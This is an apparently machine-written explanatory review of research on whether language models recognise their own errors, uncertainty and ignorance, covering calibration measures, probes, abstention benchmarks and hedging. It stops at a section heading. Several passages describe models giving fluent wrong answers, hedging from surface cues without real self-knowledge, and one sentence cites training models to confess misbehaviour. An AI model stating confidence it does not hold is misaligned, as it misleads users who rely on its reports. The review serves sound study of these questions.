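# Can Language Models Reliably Recognise Their Own Errors, Uncertainty and Ignorance?

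## The three capacities, how they are measured, and what a stable mode would be

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies turn these models into chat assistants and into agents that act on a user's behalf, and both make mistakes. Wrong answers are usually written as fluently as right ones, so readers can't easily tell them apart unless the model gives some warning. Researchers who study such warnings ask whether a language model can reliably recognise its own errors, its uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge.

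Three questions to one assistant show the difficulty. A user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the assistant begins its reply with "The answer is 3", which contradicts what the same model would write about that sum almost anywhere else. The user then asks which type of coal is brown and fibrous, and the assistant is unsure. Last, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight, without which nobody could work out the dose. In each case, adding a few words such as "is that right?" can change what the assistant does.

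Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors like the false sum in a model's own reply and let the model continue writing. In the simplest example, the model stopped writing after the error. When Tsui moved the same false sum into the user's message, the model objected and gave the right answer. Across 14 openly available models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that gap by 89.3%. Planted errors probably exaggerate the effect, though. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

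The coal question comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026). A model correctly answered "lignite" when asked directly, but said it did not know when the words "Do you know the answer?" came first. On another question, the same model admitted ignorance when asked directly but gave a detailed, false answer after the preface. Asking a model whether it knows an answer can therefore change its response, so the question is not a neutral test of what the model knows.

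In the dog example, the sensible reply is to ask what she weighs. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that models from 2024 and early 2025 often gave definite answers to questions that were missing this kind of detail. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) made the models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that it fixed the underlying reasoning.

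The meaning of these shifts is in dispute. The extra words may bring out a capacity the model already had. They may also be cues that the model has learned to answer with doubt, regardless of what it knows. If training can produce the doubt without the extra words, it matters whether the model learns to express doubt in general or only in familiar cases.

The question involves three capacities. Error recognition means noticing that a statement already in the text is false or inconsistent with the rest. Uncertainty estimation means giving an answer a level of confidence that matches its chance of being right. Recognition of ignorance means noticing that a question is unclear, rests on a mistake, or can't be answered from what the model, or anyone, knows. *Self-evaluation* is a model's judgement of its own answer, or of its chance of answering correctly before it tries. *Abstention* means declining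 to give a definite answer, including by asking for clarification. Studies define abstention differently, which affects their results. Kirichenko and colleagues also count caveats and partial answers, and use a second model to judge each response, while *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) counts only the exact words "I don't know".

### Four kinds of question a model should not simply answer

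| Kind | Example | What would settle it | Fitting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to this model | The score of a match played after the model's training data ends | A search, or a better-informed model | Admit it, or look it up |
| Unknowable | How many hairs Julius Caesar had | Nothing now available | Explain that nobody knows |
| False premise | Why Einstein refused the Nobel Prize | Correcting the question | Point out that Einstein accepted it |
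| Underspecified | The dose for a dog of unstated weight | The missing detail | Ask for it |

Researchers draw these lines in different places. Kirichenko and colleagues use six groups, adding subjective questions and "stale" ones whose answer has changed since training, and concede that their groups overlap. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses three grounds for not answering: information missing from the question, information missing from an accompanying text, and things nobody can know. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 questions at the edge of what a model has access to. The questions concern invented people and things, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and values that the researchers withheld from a supplied document. A question about an invented person could equally be classed as having a false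 premise.

A dataset can mark in advance which questions are underspecified or rest on a mistake, but not which are beyond a particular model, because that depends on the model. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a sound question as beyond a model whenever that model failed to answer it correctly. They told 18 models to reason first and then either answer, report that the question was at fault, or report that the question was sound but beyond the model's ability. They scored each kind of report by F1, a number from 0 to 100 that is high only when a model flags most of the right cases and few of the wrong ones.

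On knowledge questions, all 18 models were better at spotting faulty questions (Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0) than at admitting gaps in their knowledge (it scored 29.0). On mathematics questions, six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash, scored higher at admitting their own limits. A model can therefore seem good at recognising its ignorance on a test of unanswerable questions, yet still make up answers when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

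A single "I don't know" does not distinguish between these cases. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* gives that reply to questions that have no answer and to mathematics that is just too hard for it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates avoiding wrong answers from avoiding questions that nobody should answer as posed. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), uncertainty about the answer did not indicate whether the question had one.

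### Ignorance and inherent variety

Statisticians make a related distinction between two sources of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information reduces it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of further data would let a model improve on an estimate of 50% for heads.

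The two kinds of uncertainty can look the same in a model's word probabilities. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, giving "Finland" a probability of only 5%. The low probability is a warning sign, because only one country is correct (Sweden) and the model is unsure which. Suppose the model next writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", again with 5% on the last word. This time the low probability is harmless, because "landscapes" or "cities" would have fitted just as well. A tool that flagged every improbable word would flag "lakes" as well as "Finland".

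The underspecified question fits this scheme badly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) classes missing context as aleatoric, hence irreducible, but one reply from the dog's owner would remove the uncertainty. It is irreducible only for a model that must answer at once, and a good assistant would ask. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) makes a different criticism of the two-way split, that it is too crude for language models because it does not separate noise in the input from faults in how the model has learned to represent things. The split is still a useful reminder that doubt has more than one cause, and Ren and colleagues chose their own two categories partly because each points to an action, either asking the user or using a tool.

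### What researchers can read inside a model

A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step it gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and each $p$ is the probability that the model gave to one of them, given the question and the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities tends to give long answers low scores. Four tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.66, for example. Researchers therefore often take the $T$-th root, which gives 0.9 in this case and makes answers of different lengths comparable.

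The model computes those probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*. An *internal signal* is a pattern in the activations that carries information about whether the model knows something or is right.

*Post-training* is all the training that follows the initial stage of text prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the usual order. Developers first train the model on example answers so that it follows instructions, then on human preferences between answers. More recently, they have added training on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. These stages turn a text predictor into an assistant and also affect how readily it expresses doubt.

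A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on a small Llama model to predict, where that model was unsure of the next token, whether a larger one would be nearly certain. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles also did well on code, which suggests they had learned more than the patterns of one kind of text.

*Steering* changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers find a direction, typically by averaging the difference between activations in two conditions, then add it to the activations while the model is writing and see how the output changes. Tsui used the difference between activations for errors in the model's own text and for identical errors in the user's message. In two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, adding this direction made the models correct errors they had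 otherwise left uncorrected.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, rank these methods by what they can establish. Behaviour shows what a model does, probes show what its activations contain, and interventions such as steering show whether the model uses it. Both tools can mislead, since a powerful probe may learn the task by itself and a model may leave readable information unused.

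### Measuring confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. They can use the token probabilities, or ask for *verbal confidence*, a figure or phrase such as "80% sure". They can look at *hedging*, the "I think" and "might" that a model writes without being asked how sure it is. Or they can ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree, which is called *output consistency*. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and that users see only the text. The choice of rating scale also affects the results. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and put over three quarters of their ratings on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings.

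*Calibration* is the match between confidence and results. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps according to how many answers each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

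In this formula, $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose the same model gives ten more answers at 50% confidence and gets five right. That bin has no gap between accuracy and confidence, so the ECE over all twenty answers is half of 0.3, or 0.15. A perfect score is zero. The result depends somewhat on where the researcher sets the bin edges.

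A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this degenerate case as a reason to also report *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

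The model that always states 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, and the model with twenty answers has one of only 0.55. Its 11 right and 9 wrong answers make 99 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 30 pairs and the lower in 20, and the other 49 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 54.5/99. A model that states 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong has the opposite fault. Its AUROC is 1, but if half its answers are wrong, it is far too confident. This fault is easier to fix, because a simple rule can convert the stated numbers into calibrated ones, whereas no such rule can make a constant confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

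The *Brier score* combines the two concerns. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model that always states 60% gets 0.24, while a model that stated 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would get 0.

When a model can skip questions, the practical measures are *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those it answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines both for a system that keeps an answer only if the confidence in it passes a threshold. Moving the threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage. If the model with twenty answers keeps them all, coverage is 100% and risk is 9 in 20, or 45%. If it keeps only the answers at 90% confidence, coverage falls to 50% and risk to 40%. That is a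 small reduction in risk for skipping half the questions, as we would expect from the model's AUROC of 0.55.

Liu and colleagues point out that AUROC partly reflects how good a model is at the task itself, so one model can score higher than another because it is more skilled, even if its self-knowledge is no better. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the sensitivity of the confidence ratings (meta-d′) by the sensitivity of the answers (d′). A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence that went into the answers. The ratio works best with questions that have a fixed set of possible answers, which is one reason most studies of language models still report ECE and AUROC.

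Developers seldom publish any of these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Monitoring and control

These measures assess how informative a model's confidence is, not whether the model acts on it. Psychologists describe this difference using terms that Nelson and Narens introduced in 1990 for human memory. In their scheme, an object level performs a task, such as recalling a name, and a meta level tracks how the task is going. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. *Control* is the flow back, which can start, change or stop the task. A student who checks an exam answer because they feel unsure of it shows both. A student who feels unsure but hands the answer in anyway shows monitoring without control,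 and one who checks every answer equally, however sure of it, shows control without monitoring.

Liu and colleagues organise their survey around this loop, but warn that "metacognition" has no clear definition for language models and that many papers apply it to any rereading of an output. van Duijn and colleagues also adopt the loop, and for each finding they ask what the model monitors and whether it uses the result. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) turns the loop into a working system. The model rates its feeling of knowing before it tries a problem, and a separate learned rule uses its self-assessments to control further attempts. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) reports that current agents often have the monitoring signals but fail to use them to choose their actions.

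The most direct test is *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), which gave 524 questions and problems to 20 models current in early 2026. In five of the six tasks, the model chose an answer and then decided whether to keep or withdraw it, a formal version of asking "is that right?" The main measure is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. This difference was clear in eight models and largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 39.4 percentage points. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept almost all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, nearly all of them correct.

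Cacioli interprets the results of the five models that kept every answer as consistent with monitoring without control. They are equally consistent with no monitoring, and only evidence from inside the models could distinguish the two. The figures are also uncertain, because each model took the test only once and moving the cut-offs between the groups by five points reclassifies about half the models. Accurate models also have few errors to withdraw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a difference of 93 points on one 88-item task, but its accuracy there implies only two wrong answers.

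Şenol and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to their 3,000 boundary questions. They treat holding back an answer as control and the calibration of the answers a model does give as monitoring. Fourteen models scored between 0.31 and 0.81 on the combined scale, although nearly all of them could find an answer in a document they were given. Restraint and calibration did not reliably go together, and with only 14 models the relation remains uncertain. Restraint alone also shows little on this test, because a model that declined every question would get full marks for restraint.

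### From tendency to stable mode

Some of this behaviour is only an *elicitable tendency*, which appears under suitable prompts but not by default. A clear example is a model correcting itself after "Wait" is added. Van Duijn and colleagues cite linguists' distinction between competence and performance: a model may have a capacity even if it fails under one prompt, and success under another prompt does not show that it will use that capacity.

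A *trained disposition* is behaviour that training has made the default. Tsui fine-tuned a model on 5,306 examples of errors and their corrections, which closed 76.0% of the gap without the word "Wait". A *built-in mechanism* is a dedicated component, token or external check that produces or enforces the behaviour. *Knowing When Not to Answer* describes a gate that applies a probe to the model's activations and asks the user a clarifying question whenever the probe detects missing information. The wording of a reply does not reveal which of these produced it. The models that Ren and colleagues tested reported their uncertainty because the prompt told them to, whereas the model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* writes "I don't know" because training rewarded it.

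The word "mode" has no agreed definition, but applied to such behaviour it suggests that the model can switch into a careful state and stay there. Four criteria together define "stable mode" in a way that researchers can test experimentally.

The behaviour has to appear in ordinary use, when nobody asks about confidence and no instruction permits abstention. Cacioli's test cannot show this because it follows every answer with such a question. AbstentionBench comes closer because its main results record what models do by default.

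It has to *transfer* to subjects and kinds of question that were not in training. An average across tasks can hide a failure to transfer. In Cacioli's results, the model GLM-5 withdrew wrong answers 59.1 percentage points more often than right ones on a social reasoning task, but withdrew both at the same rate on a calibration task.

The behaviour has to *depend on an internal signal*. A model might abstain because a question resembles unanswerable questions from its training, or because its activations carry a signal that it does not know the answer. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the signal while keeping the question the same. If abstention changes with the signal, the behaviour depends on it.

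The mode also has to *persist* when a user pushes back, when a conversation runs long, and when developers train the model further for another purpose. An external gate has an advantage when a user pushes back, because the user's insistence does not change the gate's rule. But further training may still shift the activations that the gate's probe uses, and a gate that has learned to detect missing information, such as a dose, may fail to detect a false premise.

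## The view that models know more about their limits than they say

Some researchers think that language models already hold much of the information a reader would want about how far to trust an answer, but fail to express it. A model may write a wrong answer fluently even when it gave that answer a low probability. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) suggest that one reason models don't express this doubt is that they learn to write from internet text, which mostly sounds authoritative. If this view is right, developers should be able to get models to express their doubt with a suitable question, a few examples or some light training, without having to build self-knowledge from nothing.

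The best-known evidence dates from 2022 and 2023 and concerns models that companies have since replaced. Later work has supported parts of it and changed how researchers interpret the rest.

### Calibration before post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied four models that Anthropic had trained only to predict text, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

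Calibration was worse when a model had to write out its chosen answer in full instead of giving its letter. A letter is a single token, but a model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Calibration also suffered when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, with up to twenty examples to learn from. This result is awkward for the view because choosing "none of the above" requires a model to judge that every other option is wrong, which is closer to recognising ignorance than comparing concrete options is.

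Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues later showed in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that calibration does not depend on the letters. They sampled many free-form answers to each question, had another model group the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models (those without post-training) were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

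Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation of why text prediction would produce this. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% and a single alternative 30%, on questions where the favourite is right 60% of the time. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text, so the average penalty is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

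Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement if the model can tell, before its first word, how likely it is to give that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved parts of this argument and tested the rest by experiment. As they predicted, calibration broke down when models reasoned step by step, since a model can't easily predict what answer it will reach after a long chain of reasoning. Their theory adds a reason, previously missing from this view, to expect self-knowledge that nobody trained for. But it only requires the model to anticipate its own answer, not to know whether that answer is true.

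### Judging its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues next asked models to judge their own answers. They sampled an answer, put it into a new prompt as a "proposed answer", asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true", which they call P(True). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, mathematical word problems and short computer programs. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

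With only a fixed, general-purpose prompt, confidence scores were poorly calibrated. Almost all of the largest model's arithmetic answers scored above 50%, whether they were right or wrong, although right answers still tended to score higher. Adding examples from the same task improved calibration more than AUROC. This fits the view well, because the model could already separate right answers from wrong ones and the examples taught it which numbers to use.

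The model's judgement improved again when it first saw five of its own sampled answers. If asked about the third US president, it might see "Thomas Jefferson" twice and three other names once each. The gain was large on short answers and smaller on programs and word problems. But the list shows the model how much its answers vary, which it might not have been able to work out unaided, so the gain is not strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

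Models were also worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may lie close to its own boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model is overconfident about them.

### Predicting whether it knows

P(True) concerns a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the target.

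On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Results on other kinds of question were uneven:

| Test | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on the first three kinds below plus trivia: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
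| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained model did worst on missing words, where its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. It gave low estimates to nearly all of these questions, including those it could answer. The word problems are the fairest test of transfer, because neither version had trained on them. Broader training raised the AUROC there from 0.624 to 0.752, but it also made a mostly underconfident model overconfident.

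P(IK) did respond sensibly to information in the prompt. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, though the training had included no such articles.

These results leave open whether P(IK) measures what the model knows or just how hard the question is. To find out, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different texts and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 46.3% to questions that only it could answer and 40.8% to those that only model B could answer. For model B, the averages were 47.7% and 40.9%. P(IK) therefore reflected what each model itself knew, but only slightly. They also trained model A to predict which questions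 model B could answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.846, against 0.872 when model B predicted its own performance. With the roles reversed, the two models did equally well. Most of the success of P(IK) on trivia could therefore come from recognising which questions are hard for models in general.

### Putting confidence into words

Users never see the numbers behind either of these measures. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to write its confidence after its answer. They used about 10,000 questions on addition, subtraction and similar tasks, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence figure equal to its accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got a type right 59% of the time, every question of that type was labelled "59%".

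They then tested the model on different arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220. A constant guess scored 0.341, and the probabilities GPT-3 had originally assigned to its answers scored 0.374. But on multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than a constant guess (0.155 against 0.153), and the original probabilities did best, at 0.104.

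Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 was using something it had before the training. Fifty examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, worked almost as well as the full training, even though they covered only a tiny fraction of the tasks. They also checked whether simple rules, such as giving lower confidence to longer numbers, could explain the results. Those rules were clearly worse on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127), but almost as good on questions with several answers (0.297 against 0.290). Lin and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The labels are a further reason for caution, because every question of a type had the same label, so the training rewarded the model for recognising hard types of question rather than its individual mistakes.

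Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, turned from mistakes to ignorance. Their dataset, SelfAware, contains 1,032 questions that three annotators agreed nobody could answer, and 2,337 similar ones with known answers. The unanswerable questions are of five kinds:

- questions without a scientific consensus, such as whether we are alone in the universe
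- guesses about the future
- matters of taste
- problems with too many variables
- philosophical puzzles

Yin and colleagues tested 20 models and counted a reply as uncertain if its wording resembled a sentence from a stock list of uncertain ones. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 had the best F1 score of the models, 75.47, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93. Both scores are based on only 100 questions. A model that expressed doubt about every question in the full dataset would score about 47.

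Yin and colleagues concluded that models have an intrinsic capacity for self-knowledge. Their test can't establish that, because a model could do well by recognising the style of a philosophical puzzle. The scoring also treats doubt about an answerable question as a mistake. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of those questions correctly, and it would have lost marks for admitting that it didn't know the rest. Researchers still use the dataset. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

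### What post-training changes

If base models are well calibrated and assistants are not, post-training is the likely cause. The best-known illustration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), based on the same set of multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right, but afterwards the match was much worse. Calibration also varied widely between models of that period. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical exam questions, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

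A model can keep information about which answers are right even when training leaves it poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that a version of their model trained on human preferences was badly overconfident, but that raising its *temperature* to 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests. Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities, so 99% and 1% for two options would become about 86% and 14%. Applying the same adjustment to every question adds no information about which answers are right, so that information must have survived the training. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier training might do damage that temperature can't repair.

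Nakkiran and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning for instruction-following systematically broke calibration. The most recent results are more mixed. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, hedging, and the numbers that models stated. We would expect this order if information gets lost between the model's probabilities and its words. Instruction training made the token probabilities less well calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it improved the calibration of hedges and stated numbers.

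### From "can be elicited" to "already there"

The case for the view rests on an inference that its supporters seldom spell out:

1. With a suitable prompt, a few examples or some training, a model's confidence tracks whether its answers are right.
2. The prompt, examples or training supplied too little to create this ability.
3. If they did not create the ability, the model already had it.
4. Therefore the model had the ability all along, and when it shows no doubt in ordinary use, what fails is expression.

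Good evidence supports premise 1 on at least some tasks, and premise 3 is hard to deny, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2. That premise is more plausible the less the researchers supplied to the model. They supplied almost nothing for lettered questions, where the largest models were fairly well calibrated without any examples. A model given fifty solved sums had more opportunity to learn during the experiment. P(IK) is the weakest case, because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on a record of which questions it got right. That record came from outside the model, and the failure on the missing-word task suggests that some of what the model learned was about trivia.

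One result from SelfAware can easily support either reading. Examples in the prompt raised the score of one version of GPT-3 by 27.96 points. Yin and colleagues describe this as the model acquiring self-knowledge from the instructions and examples, but they also call the capacity intrinsic. If the model acquired self-knowledge from the prompt, premise 2 is false for this result.

"Already had it" is also ambiguous. A model might hold a ready estimate of its reliability, or only the information it needs to work one out when asked. Similarly, most people can say how many windows their home has, but only after picturing the rooms and counting. The difference matters for a stable mode, because an estimate that is worked out only when somebody asks can't affect what the model does the rest of the time. Even a ready estimate might not influence whether the model abstains.

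### Honest doubt with imperfect knowledge

Yona and colleagues defend a narrower version of the view. They think models can report how settled they are on an answer, but doubt that models can reliably tell which of their answers are true.

Yona and colleagues base their doubt on how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring wrong answers down to 5% of all questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28%, and the loss would become negligible only at 0.95 or above. They call this loss a "utility tax" and think most developers won't accept it, so their models keep guessing.

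Their alternative is for the model to give the answer and hedge it. They measure the model's confidence in an answer $A$ by sampling $k$ further answers and counting how many contradict it:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of samples that contradict } A}{k}$$

They compare this confidence with how sure the reply sounds to a reader. If four of ten samples contradict the answer, confidence is 0.6. A reply that sounds 95% sure is then off by 0.35, while one that sounds 60% sure is *faithful*. On a version of this measure where 0.5 means that hedging is unrelated to confidence and 1 is perfect, current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so by this standard they express their uncertainty poorly.

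Yona and colleagues acknowledge the rival view that models do represent the truth and that researchers need better probes to find it. They consider the search worthwhile but doubt that it will succeed for obscure facts. As part of their evidence, they cite OpenAI's work training models to confess to misbehaviour, which did not lead the models to confess to factual errors. The models may have had no information about those errors, but it is equally possible that the training was poor at getting them to report it.

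Faithfulness is an easier goal partly because a model can meet it and still be wrong. A model that confidently gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. A hedge also can't be more informative than the confidence behind it. If that confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly, the hedges will too, and the reader has to decide which doubtful answers to check. But the reader does see the answers, including the right ones that a more cautious model would have withheld.

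Faithful hedging also has to depend on the model's own internal state. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could instead learn to hedge whenever a question mentions somebody obscure. Its replies would then seem suitably cautious even when it knew the answer.

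## The view that apparent self-knowledge comes from cues in the question and the prompt

A model might hedge whenever a question mentions somebody obscure, and this worry applies to much of the evidence for hidden self-knowledge. A model may write "I don't know" because the question looks like one that people can't answer, or because the prompt encourages caution, without using any information about itself. Similarly, someone who has never studied philosophy can say "I don't know" when asked for the meaning of life, because they can tell from the question alone that it has no agreed answer.

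Several kinds of cue could produce this behaviour. The wording of a question often shows how hard it is, as when a multiplication involves long numbers. The topic may be one that few people write about. Post-training teaches models set phrases of humility, and they may learn which questions usually go with those phrases. Some prompts list "unknown" as a possible answer. All these cues are in the text, so an outside observer can use them too. If they explain a model's apparent self-knowledge, that observer should be able to predict the model's mistakes about as well as the model can.

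### Predicting mistakes from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. The classifier's input came from a text encoder, a small program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, so it can store few facts, and it received no information from inside Llama. Even so, the classifier reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

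Part of the explanation is that the subject of a question helps to predict mistakes, since a model may be strong in science and weak in history. The form also helps, because even a guesser gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. A classifier can also learn which subjects have faulty marking. For example, if a dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers will be marked wrong.

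To limit the first of these clues, Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different subjects. On one set of short factual questions, the encoder's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and that of a probe on Llama's own activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Much of the probe's original success therefore came from recognising the subject. But its lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13, which suggests that Llama's activations also contained more specific information. On questions that need long answers, the same control cut the lead from 0.15 to 0.07. These leads probably overstate self-knowledge, since Llama also processes questions better than a tiny encoder does and may pick up cues that the encoder misses.

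### Invented names and false premises

Questions that nobody can answer may be even easier to spot. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the UnknownBench dataset in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*. They wanted questions that no model could have learned to answer. Because they couldn't search the vast training texts for gaps, they used questions about things that don't exist. For one part, they took invented names for animals, foods, medicines and so on from an online generator and put them into 10 to 15 question templates for each category. For another, they replaced a random noun in real questions with an invented one. A third part uses questions with false premises. Each part has a matching set of answerable questions.

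GPT-4 did best of the models tested, declining 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. The base version of Llama 2 13B declined about 7% of each, while the chat version declined 30.9% of the unanswerable questions and 13.4% of the answerable ones. Post-training therefore made the model more likely to decline, especially when the question was unanswerable. The model may have learned to express information it already had, or it may have learned which kinds of question call for a refusal.

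The second explanation is plausible because an invented word can look odd, and replacing a random noun with an invented word often produces a nonsensical sentence. A question that is merely too hard lacks these cues. GPT-4 correctly answered only 53.7% of the unaltered real questions, but declined only 12.1% of answerable questions across the whole dataset. Liu, Wang and colleagues matched answers by their wording and so missed some correct ones, but GPT-4 still seems to have answered many real questions wrongly instead of declining them. Seo and colleagues make a related objection to SelfAware, whose labels stay the same whichever model is answering.

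### When the prompt offers a way out

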